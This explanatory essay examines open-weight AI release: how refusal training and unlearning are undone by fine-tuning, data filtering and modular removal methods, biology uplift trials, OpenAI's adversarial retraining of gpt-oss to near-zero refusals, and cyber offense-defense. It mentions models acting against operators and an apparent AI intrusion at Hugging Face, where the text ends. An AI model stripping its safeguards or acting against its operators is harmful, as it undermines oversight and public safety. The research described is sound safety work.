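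By the end of 2026 Buterin was arguing mostly with safety advocates. On October 31, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticized the idea that worried employees should quit AI companies and speak out, which Alexander called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would still prefer a global pause. If that fails, his fallback, Plan C, is for the companies that care most about keeping AI aligned with human aims to get as far ahead as they can. Just short of superintelligence, they would pause together, use their lead for safety research, and release the result just before less careful rivals catch up.

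Buterin, who counts Alexander among his heroes, replied four weeks later in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He claimed only "medium confidence" in his views, but argued that Plan C is much the same as the openly nationalist race that some American technology founders want, because in both, people who are sure of their own goodness rush to build something dangerous before anyone else. He reasoned that the natural response is to share AI with everyone if it will be a revolution like industrialization, and to ask why anyone is building it if it may soon destroy the world. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also warned that if several groups adopted the plan, it could become a race among laboratories, each of which might treat faster development by the others as a threat.

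Open weights help determine how long a lead careful companies have over less careful ones. Alexander gives examples of six-month and two-month leads. If a less careful laboratory can build on an open model that is three months behind, the careful companies' lead is at most about three months. Alexander had already complained in 2015 that openness has this effect. Buterin counts the shorter lead as a benefit. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argued that published weights reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people defensive tools. He expressed sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and had trouble taking seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers" for training on the outputs of closed models.

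He judged Plan C by a standard from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, stronger in the hands of people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Plan C fails this test because any group convinced of its own virtue could follow it. But a general-purpose model has the same weakness, since it helps whoever downloads it. Open weights pass the test only if wide access favors defenders, and d/acc's call to accelerate defensive technology implies that defenders don't have the advantage by default.

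Buterin also asked what he would do if he expected superintelligence soon and opposed open weights. EconoTimes describes a proposal that fits this case, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions. This would guard against a monopoly by making it harder for any one organization to control the full set, without publishing the weights. But rival governments would have to agree on where the pieces go and when to combine them, and the need for that kind of agreement is a large part of what makes a global pause difficult.

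## Whether safeguards can survive release

Buterin's divided weights would keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands. A simpler answer to the safety objection would be to publish a model that cannot do dangerous things and stays that way when strangers retrain it, which researchers call tamper resistance. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, because anyone with enough data and computing power can eventually teach a model almost anything. A developer can at most increase the amount of each that retraining requires.

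### Why refusal training is shallow

People have repeatedly undone refusal training on released models at little cost. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without safeguards.

Safeguards are weak because of the order in which a model learns. It picks up nearly all its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. In post-training, a much shorter stage, developers teach it to answer questions and decline harmful requests. Post-training mostly affects which abilities the model uses, while the abilities themselves stay in the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it.

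Refusal training leaves knowledge of dangerous subjects in the model, so someone can undo the training without knowing anything about those subjects. If the developer kept that knowledge out of the model, that person would have to supply it.

Some researchers have tried to delete knowledge after training, a method called machine unlearning. Developers of such defenses often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both report that when other teams attack these defenses, the best hold for only several hundred steps of retraining (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing many attacks and defenses under the same conditions, found that current defenses added after pretraining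 largely fail. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to obscure dangerous knowledge without removing it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they tried to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

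The researchers compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

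The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The researchers noticed that a model could get 46% right by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model was never shown the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on subjects outside biology did not drop.

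The team then attacked its own models by retraining them on the withheld kind of text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted, and filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best defenses added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly eroded circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. This matters in practice because most fine-tuning is of this harmless kind.

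The filter failed when the researchers gave the model the information in its prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model given the relevant summary answered well, much as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking prevented this until they also retrained the model, and no defense withstood retraining combined with the summaries. The researchers also tried training on false biology, but this failed too and sometimes left the models with more of the unwanted knowledge.

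O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find a dangerous fact, so can the person using it, which means the model adds little. This is a fair argument about facts, but it is less convincing about the practical help that most worries safety advocates, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, where a model might make good use of a textbook its user cannot follow. According to *Open Technical Problems*, which counts this among its 16 unsolved problems, nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can search performs as well on realistic work as one that learned the subject. A forum post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises a related doubt about future systems that could work out the missing knowledge themselves.

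### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps may not be much of a barrier, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred has the resources to run more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable training data were available.

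The protection from filtering depends mostly on how hard the removed data are to get. Building the WMDP test questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and that material is only a harmless stand-in for dangerous data. Experts would have to write the dangerous material, and a group that has such experts needs the model's help less. This is the best argument for filtering, though nobody has measured how good the data must be to undo it.

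Maiwald and colleagues found that data filtering can be undone for little money when the missing data are easy to get. They studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and hardly changed their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. But training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most $80 of chip time. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, retraining a model a hundred times larger would cost several thousand dollars, still within reach of a small group. They concluded that filtering may need to be combined with controls on the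 models or the data.

Rathi and Radford's results are more encouraging about filtering at scale. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, because an otherwise harmless document can contain a few sentences on the dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, which counts against the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

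Filtering training data does not suit every kind of harm. Teams that removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to describe a laboratory method, but not to show tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. Results also vary between developers. *Open Technical Problems* cites a finding that one version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and observes that companies rarely publish enough detail about their filters for anyone to learn why.

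### Parts that a developer can remove

Filtering the training data also removes knowledge from the developer's own model, and the developer may have paying customers in vaccine research who need it. Training a second model for them on unfiltered data doubles the training cost.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI consulting and research company, proposed a way around this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module learns from all of them and the rest of the model learns from only some. Deleting the module before release removes most of the model's virology knowledge, and the developer can keep the full version for customers it trusts.

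Researchers tested a method for removing chosen subjects from a model on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a private codebase. One training run gave them five versions of the model, each close to what a separate run on filtered data would produce, with a fifth of the compute. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the versions with subjects removed fell further behind a complete model on those subjects but stayed close to it on everything else.

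GRAM is also less affected than filtering by mistakes in sorting the data. When the researchers labeled only half of the data, the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as a complete model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had reported the same tolerance in an earlier method on which GRAM builds. The 60% figure still represents substantial ability in the removed subjects, although Roland and colleagues think that much of a small model's score on any subject reflects general command of language.

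GRAM held up about as well as filtering when the team retrained the models to recover the lost knowledge. But the test used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker to recover part of the knowledge. No one has tried GRAM at the scale of a leading model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied a related technique to a model of 32 billion parameters, but to remove bad behaviors learned in training rather than knowledge. Anthropic calls the GRAM results preliminary and is not sure it will ever use the method in its products.

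In October, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to models that have already finished pretraining. The team, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, moved hazardous knowledge into new sections of the model and then removed those sections. On a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from China's Alibaba, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 83% to 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. After further training on 250 million tokens, the score rose to 43%, while with the best rival method it rose from 44% back to 78%.

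These numbers are weaker evidence for open release than they appear. Jin and colleagues did the further training on the complete model, with the removable sections still attached to absorb whatever it learned about biology, and cut them out afterward. Someone who downloads the public version gets only what is left. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the knowledge back, but it doesn't test whether the knowledge stays out when outsiders retrain the public version, especially on hazardous material.

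*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) instead tries to make the released model bad at learning the forbidden subject later, by damping the training signal where that learning would take place. This directly addresses the weakness of filtering. Earlier defenses did badly when outsiders attacked them, so independent tests will matter more than the first results.

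### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

Filtering suits biology because a fairly small set of specialist texts contains most of what a developer would want to remove. It is less suited to hacking because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the program does, and so does repairing it. Companies also train their models heavily on programming because customers pay for it. *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defense in computer security.

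A recent Chinese model suggests that hacking ability depends more on practice than on pretraining text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had let its GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model uses the same pretrained base as its predecessor and "every gain comes from post-training". Filtering the pretraining text alone would therefore not have prevented those gains. Z.ai could have skipped the practice, but anyone with a good enough coding model and the computing power could add it.

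The modular methods reduced cyber scores, but on tests that don't closely resemble hacking. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the text of security papers. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Their checks on general ability included no test of programming, the skill one would most expect to suffer. On one of their three models, removing the cyber knowledge cut the score on grade-school math problems from 71% to 54%, though later training recovered most of the loss.

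Even if a developer could completely remove a model's hacking ability, deciding whether to do so would be awkward because defenders use the same skill. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI with offensive ability.

### What lasting safeguards would change for each side

A safeguard that survived retraining would greatly weaken the safety case's premise that users can strip a model's protections. In that case's invented example, with a 5% chance of a harm of 100, waiting was worth 7.6 and releasing now 5. If a filter reduced the harm to 25 and the benefit from 10 to 9, releasing now would be worth 7.75 and waiting 6.65. An advocate whose main fear is biological misuse would then have good reason to support the release, even though nobody could recall the model.

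Present methods offer only partial protection after release. In biology, they turn an almost free modification into a project that needs specialist data, which should stop casual misuse and slow down a less skilled group. They do little against an organized group, and they have done little so far in cybersecurity. They also don't address most loss-of-control worries, because a model without virology knowledge can still act against its operators' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the effectiveness of these safeguards in real use as a key gap in the evidence. One reason is that developers seldom check how well safeguards hold up. *Open Technical Problems* found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose maker had reported retraining it for harm as a test before release.

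In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei called modular training promising. Judd Rosenblatt, who worked on GRAM, went further. According to AE Studio, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that the strongest open models should be American, with their dangerous abilities removed before release.

Many accelerationists could accept that bargain. A startup that wants cheap, capable software loses almost nothing if its model is poor at virology. Scientists would lose more. In the Shanghai experiments, biology and health questions made up 15% of a broad knowledge test but accounted for more than half of the decline in scores after the biology removal.

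Howard would object to GRAM on grounds of power, because it is designed to produce the split he warned of, with a restricted model for the public and the full one for insiders. At present, the company would choose which subjects go into the removable modules and who may have the full model. He may take some comfort that filters are easy to reverse, since a university laboratory with its own virology data could train the subject back in for legitimate work. A safeguard strong enough to stop a terrorist from doing the same would also stop the laboratory, unless the developer gave it the full model.

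## How much risk a release adds: the method and the biology studies

Outsiders can remove most safeguards from a published model, so the danger of publishing it depends on how much an unguarded copy helps someone who already has the internet, textbooks and other AI systems. This added danger is called marginal risk. Zuckerberg's rough test for it is whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick web search would. Researchers have worked hard to measure marginal risk in biology, where safety advocates fear the worst attacks.

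### Six steps for analyzing a threat

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method. The 25 authors, among them employees of Meta and Hugging Face, wanted analysts to take one kind of misuse at a time and do six things:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
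3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The method's results do not always favor openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models add considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. People have long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but an amateur can now make them easily with an open model fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop, and their safeguards are easy to get around.

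One possible threat is a small group that wants to start an epidemic with a known pathogen. The existing risk looks low. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, cites a database that lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. At least half of the 36 killed nobody. The existing defenses include the police, checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the difficulty of the laboratory work itself. New defenses are expensive. The RAND report puts the cost of developing a complex vaccine at over $1 billion, while a university laboratory might recreate a dangerous virus for $100,000. The main uncertainty is how capable models will become. The remaining step, the fourth, is evidence that open models add to the risk. Few people had looked for it properly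 when Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of different threats and found six of them incomplete.

The paper acknowledges that its method covers only part of a decision to publish. The method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The paper also leaves out the possibility that AI systems might take over, so a finding of low marginal risk does not answer Yudkowsky's argument.

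### A study with no comparison group

One of the incomplete analyses was the best-known experiment on open weights and biology. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. Each played a bioterrorist who was open about his aims and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain a pandemic virus. Meta's own chat model almost always refused. The second version, nicknamed "Spicy", which other developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning to ignore its safety training, nearly always tried to help.

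No participant collected all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one came very close. The researchers then found they could get each missing piece from the Spicy model by asking the right question. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would let more people obtain pandemic viruses, no matter how well the developer had safeguarded the models. They proposed making developers legally liable for catastrophes.

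In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn pointed out that the experiment had no control group limited to a search engine, so it could not show that Llama 2 added anything. 1a3orn proposed that evidence of this kind must establish both that the model supplies information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making the weapon. If the hard part is growing or testing the material, a model that explains the theory helps little.

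1a3orn also checked every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues. The citations led to statements by Anthropic based on data outsiders could not see, to speculation, and to an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that also lacked a comparison group. 1a3orn's best point was that such experiments could not have shown open models to be safe even if they were. In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, one of the Llama 2 researchers accepted some of the criticism but defended the paper's claim about future models. Kapoor and colleagues later found that the Llama 2 study lacked four of their six steps, including any evidence of marginal risk.

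### Two controlled studies and a government report in 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 did have comparison groups. Mouton and colleagues organized 15 small teams to plan a biological attack for a fictional cult, terrorist group or military company. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9 and judged none good enough to carry out. In the main comparison of 12 teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce.

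The study was small, and the choice of people affected the results more than access to AI did. The team with the best plan succeeded by reading scientific papers carefully. One of the models also refused many questions, so its results are weak evidence about a published model whose safeguards someone has removed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger test, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, then asked for written answers on five stages of making a biological weapon. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant,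 but OpenAI warned that with 100 people it could have detected only a very large effect. It also noted that participants found detailed instructions online more easily than expected, even for quite dangerous agents.

These results shaped the first official American judgment on open weights. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study them. The agency received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from a similar closed model, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

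By that standard, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and how long open models took to match closed ones, and to be ready to restrict access later. Its fact sheet limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". The agency also saw a weakness in its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release, too late to prevent it.

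Since then, open models have moved much closer to closed ones, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found that the United States had no enforceable rules written specifically for open-weight models. NTIA also wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than public information on the internet did. Later studies have made that statement out of date, at least for work that people can do at a computer.

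### Novices at a computer and in the laboratory

In February 2026 two teams published trials with much stronger models, all from the first half of 2025 or a little later. One trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came from Scale AI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of hard biology questions and computer exercises. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models at once, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

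Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with the models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so more skillful users could presumably have got more out of them. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards.

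Companies have run similar tests on their own models. Zhang and colleagues report that novices in Anthropic's 2025 trials were noticeably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they had Claude's help. This was part of why the company put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

A plan also has to be carried out in a laboratory, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They received safety training but no instructions or protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have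 access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

Four people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with the models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which Hong and colleagues had not planned in advance, the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that the models reduced the chance of success.

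Users also became less impressed with the models over the weeks. The models often gave wrong details on the task that required the most precise design work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The two trials used models of about the same generation, so the difference between four times and 1.4 times comes mainly from the kind of work. This supports 1a3orn's second condition. Knowledge is only one of the obstacles, and many beginners who can get good answers still cannot do what the answers describe. It is also a reason to doubt claims about danger that rest on test scores alone. But Hong and colleagues ended their trial after eight weeks, and participants who had got further by then might have finished sooner if it had continued. They also cannot rule out a doubling of the success rate.

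### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to a danger level that OpenAI calls "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

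Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to answer both questions by acting as the attacker. They assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without much effect on its other abilities. They then trained it on biology problems while letting it browse the web, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They also trained it for hacking in a similar way.

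The retrained model did better in biology than before, but it still fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. Since o3 was below the High level, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was too. In separate tests with SecureBio, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web access. In OpenAI's own tests, it did about as well as other open models or slightly better, and on most tests some open model already matched the version that OpenAI planned to publish. The company released gpt-oss in August.

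This is the clearest case of a developer publishing a capable model after explicitly calculating its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had not retrained the competing open models in the same way, and so underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the claim that it added little risk. But the biology tests were all written, and nobody checked whether the retrained model helped people in a laboratory, although the summer's trial with novices suggests that written tests exaggerate that kind of help.

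The choice of o3 is more debatable. Wallace and colleagues used a version that never refused, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking a closed model or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts. If closed models are much harder to trick than OpenAI assumed, publishing gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison shows. Zhang's volunteers got sensitive answers easily in the same period, which supports the assumption.

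Özcan and colleagues objected that OpenAI had measured its own model against "a moving target" and had judged it with no outside oversight. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. The objection about a moving target applies to any rule that compares a new model with whatever is already available.

### What to compare a release with

The risk a release adds depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 would-be attackers succeeds with the internet alone, 2 in 1,000 succeed with a closed model that usually refuses, and 5 in 1,000 succeed with an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed. Publishing the open model adds 4 successes per 1,000 compared with the internet alone and 3 compared with the closed model. If an equally capable open model is already public, publishing a second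 one adds none.

Hong's trial compared volunteers who used unscreened models with volunteers who used none, so it measures what AI adds to the internet. OpenAI based its decision mostly on comparisons with other models. People misapply these studies when they cite the first kind to criticize a release, or the second kind to show that AI in general is safe.

Better safeguards on closed models raise the marginal risk of open ones. In the example, if closed developers improve their safeguards until their model helps attackers no more than the internet does, the open model adds 4 successes instead of 3, even though the open model itself is unchanged.

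The biggest problem comes from comparing each release with existing open models, as NTIA's third condition requires. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the last one, and a regulator or company considers 5% acceptable, every release passes. But the increases compound, so the risk is about double the original after 14 releases and more than four times the original after 30, even though nobody decided to accept that much risk.

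A fixed baseline avoids this. If the rule allowed no more than a 50% increase over the risk in some chosen year, the ninth release would fail, because nine increases of 5% compound to about 55%. The ninth developer would reasonably object that its own release adds only 5%, and that refusing it would prevent little if a competitor published an equivalent model the next month. Both the rule and the objection would be right, because the fixed baseline measures the combined effect of all the releases, while the comparison with existing models measures the effect of one. A government setting limits needs the combined figure, while a company deciding about one model tends to look at the effect of its own release.

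NTIA wrote that comparing a model with existing systems does not make it wise to publish an unsafe one just because others are equally unsafe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against any baseline. It also recommends deciding in advance which changes after release should trigger a new evaluation.

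### Why accelerationists distrust arguments about future models

Gopal and colleagues wrote mainly about models that did not yet exist, as safety advocates often have. Several advocates complained under 1a3orn's post that supporters of open source kept refuting a claim about current models that nobody serious was making. The supporters had reasons to be suspicious.

One objection is that tests of current models can never refute a claim about future ones. If Llama 2 helps a would-be terrorist, the finding counts as a warning, and if it doesn't, the danger is said to lie in its successors. 1a3orn thought that researchers making a purely theoretical argument should make it carefully instead of attaching it to an irrelevant experiment. To show how little the theory proved, 1a3orn imagined a world that invented good search engines only in 2020. Someone there could correctly warn that search makes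 dangerous knowledge easier to find than printed journals do, but few people would conclude that the government should ban search engines.

Timing is also in dispute. 1a3orn found that Seger and colleagues described dangers at some indefinite future time but recommended that developers and governments act soon. When a defender of the Llama 2 study called for temporary rules while researchers gathered better evidence, another participant replied that AI rules would probably never be temporary, because regulators avoid risk and some campaigners wanted the limits on computing power to fall over time. This critic would have worried much less if safety advocates had promised to push for limits that rose as tests found no problems.

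Secrecy makes the disagreement worse. A SecureBio employee said that people who work on biological threats often know things that would be dangerous to publish, and base their views partly on that knowledge. 1a3orn answered that if people want laws passed based on secret information, their reasoning must be beyond reproach, and they should pay people who disagree to check it.

These are good objections to particular papers and proposals, but arguments about future models could still be right. One supporter of open source in the discussion thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument, because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything, and preferred to ask whether it helps with weapons more than with other work. NTIA also admits that evidence may arrive only after a release, so someone who always waits for evidence will sometimes wait too long.

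Predictions made in 2023 have a mixed record. Dario Amodei told Congress that year that AI systems might be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon within two or three years, unless developers added safeguards. By 2025 the models answered hard questions far better, and Anthropic strengthened its protections in response to its own results, but the models did not get most novices through the laboratory work. On the other side of the dispute, one commenter thought it quite possible that within two years the government would ban open models capable of GPT-4-level work, and no such ban came.

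An argument about the future is much easier to test if its author names the result that would trigger a restriction. Examples include the trial of amateurs that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed and OpenAI's High level. An accelerationist could accept such a threshold without conceding that any current model has reached it.

### What small studies can show about rare disasters

These studies all measure whether volunteers write better plans or finish more laboratory tasks. None measures attacks, although fear of a single attack that kills millions drives the debate.

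*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, roughly estimates that releasing open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping such models behind good safeguards. Nearly all of these deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic as deadly as Covid, which the post says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the full figure requires a chance of about 0.33%, or worse pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows.

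Waiting cannot show whether the estimate is correct. If the added chance were 0.1% a year, ten years would pass without such a pandemic 99% of the time. An accelerationist who points to years of open releases without a catastrophe is right about the record, but it would probably look the same whether the estimate were correct or open models added no risk at all. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

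Trials are also limited because few participants succeed. Only nine of the 153 people in Hong's study completed the core tasks, so one or two more or fewer successes in either group would have altered the result noticeably. Researchers would need tens of thousands of volunteers to learn whether a model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Even a trial that large would test student volunteers, while the danger comes from a few people with unusual skill, money and determination.

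The risk a release adds depends heavily on whom the model helps. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. If AI mostly helps people like this, many more might try and still fail. Helping trained biologists would affect far fewer people, but each would be much closer to success. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though only the experts had the version that never refused.

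Hong's trial is evidence against the claim that leading models from mid-2025 made beginners ten times as successful in the laboratory, since its range ends at 2.62. It is much weaker evidence that those models made no difference, because the same range includes a doubling. Open models have since caught up with the closed models in the trial, so its results now roughly describe what people can download.

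## Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

Studies of marginal risk measure how much a release helps attackers. Defenders can download the same model, and the accelerationists' defense argument holds only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Researchers call this comparison the offense-defense balance. Most of the evidence comes from hacking, where both attackers and defenders already use open models.

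### What decides the balance

Hackers look for flaws in the software on a company's servers so they can break in, and the software's maker looks for the same flaws to repair them. AI makes the search easier for both, and the strongest models are far better at it than the rest. In May 2026 university researchers published ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn 898 reported flaws in real software into working attacks. According to the results quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120, GPT-5.4 with 54, and every other model with fewer than 15.

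Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the owners of affected machines install the fix, and publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look. In December 2025, the developers of React, which many websites use, announced a serious flaw together with its fix. According to CrowdStrike data reported by SiliconANGLE, working attack code appeared the next day, and two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours. In the first half of 2026, attackers adopted newly published attack code within 48 hours in 88% of cases.

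Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 servers run a flawed program. After a fix is released, 5,000 of them never get it, and the number still exposed among the other 95,000 halves every ten days. Attackers who are ready two days after the release can reach about 88,000 servers. Those who need a month can reach about 17,000, and those who need four months can reach about 5,000, after which further delay hardly helps. Keeping a capable model away from attackers for a few months could therefore prevent most of the damage from flaws that defenders have already found.

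A head start helps defenders much less in biology. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first countries began vaccinating the public that December, faster than for any earlier vaccine. Nearly another year passed before half the world's people had received a first dose, so a head start of several months would achieve little.

Defenders also need to be able to use a strong model. Some cannot afford one, and in July 2026 Hugging Face found that paying for one did not guarantee being able to use it.

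### How Hugging Face investigated an AI intruder

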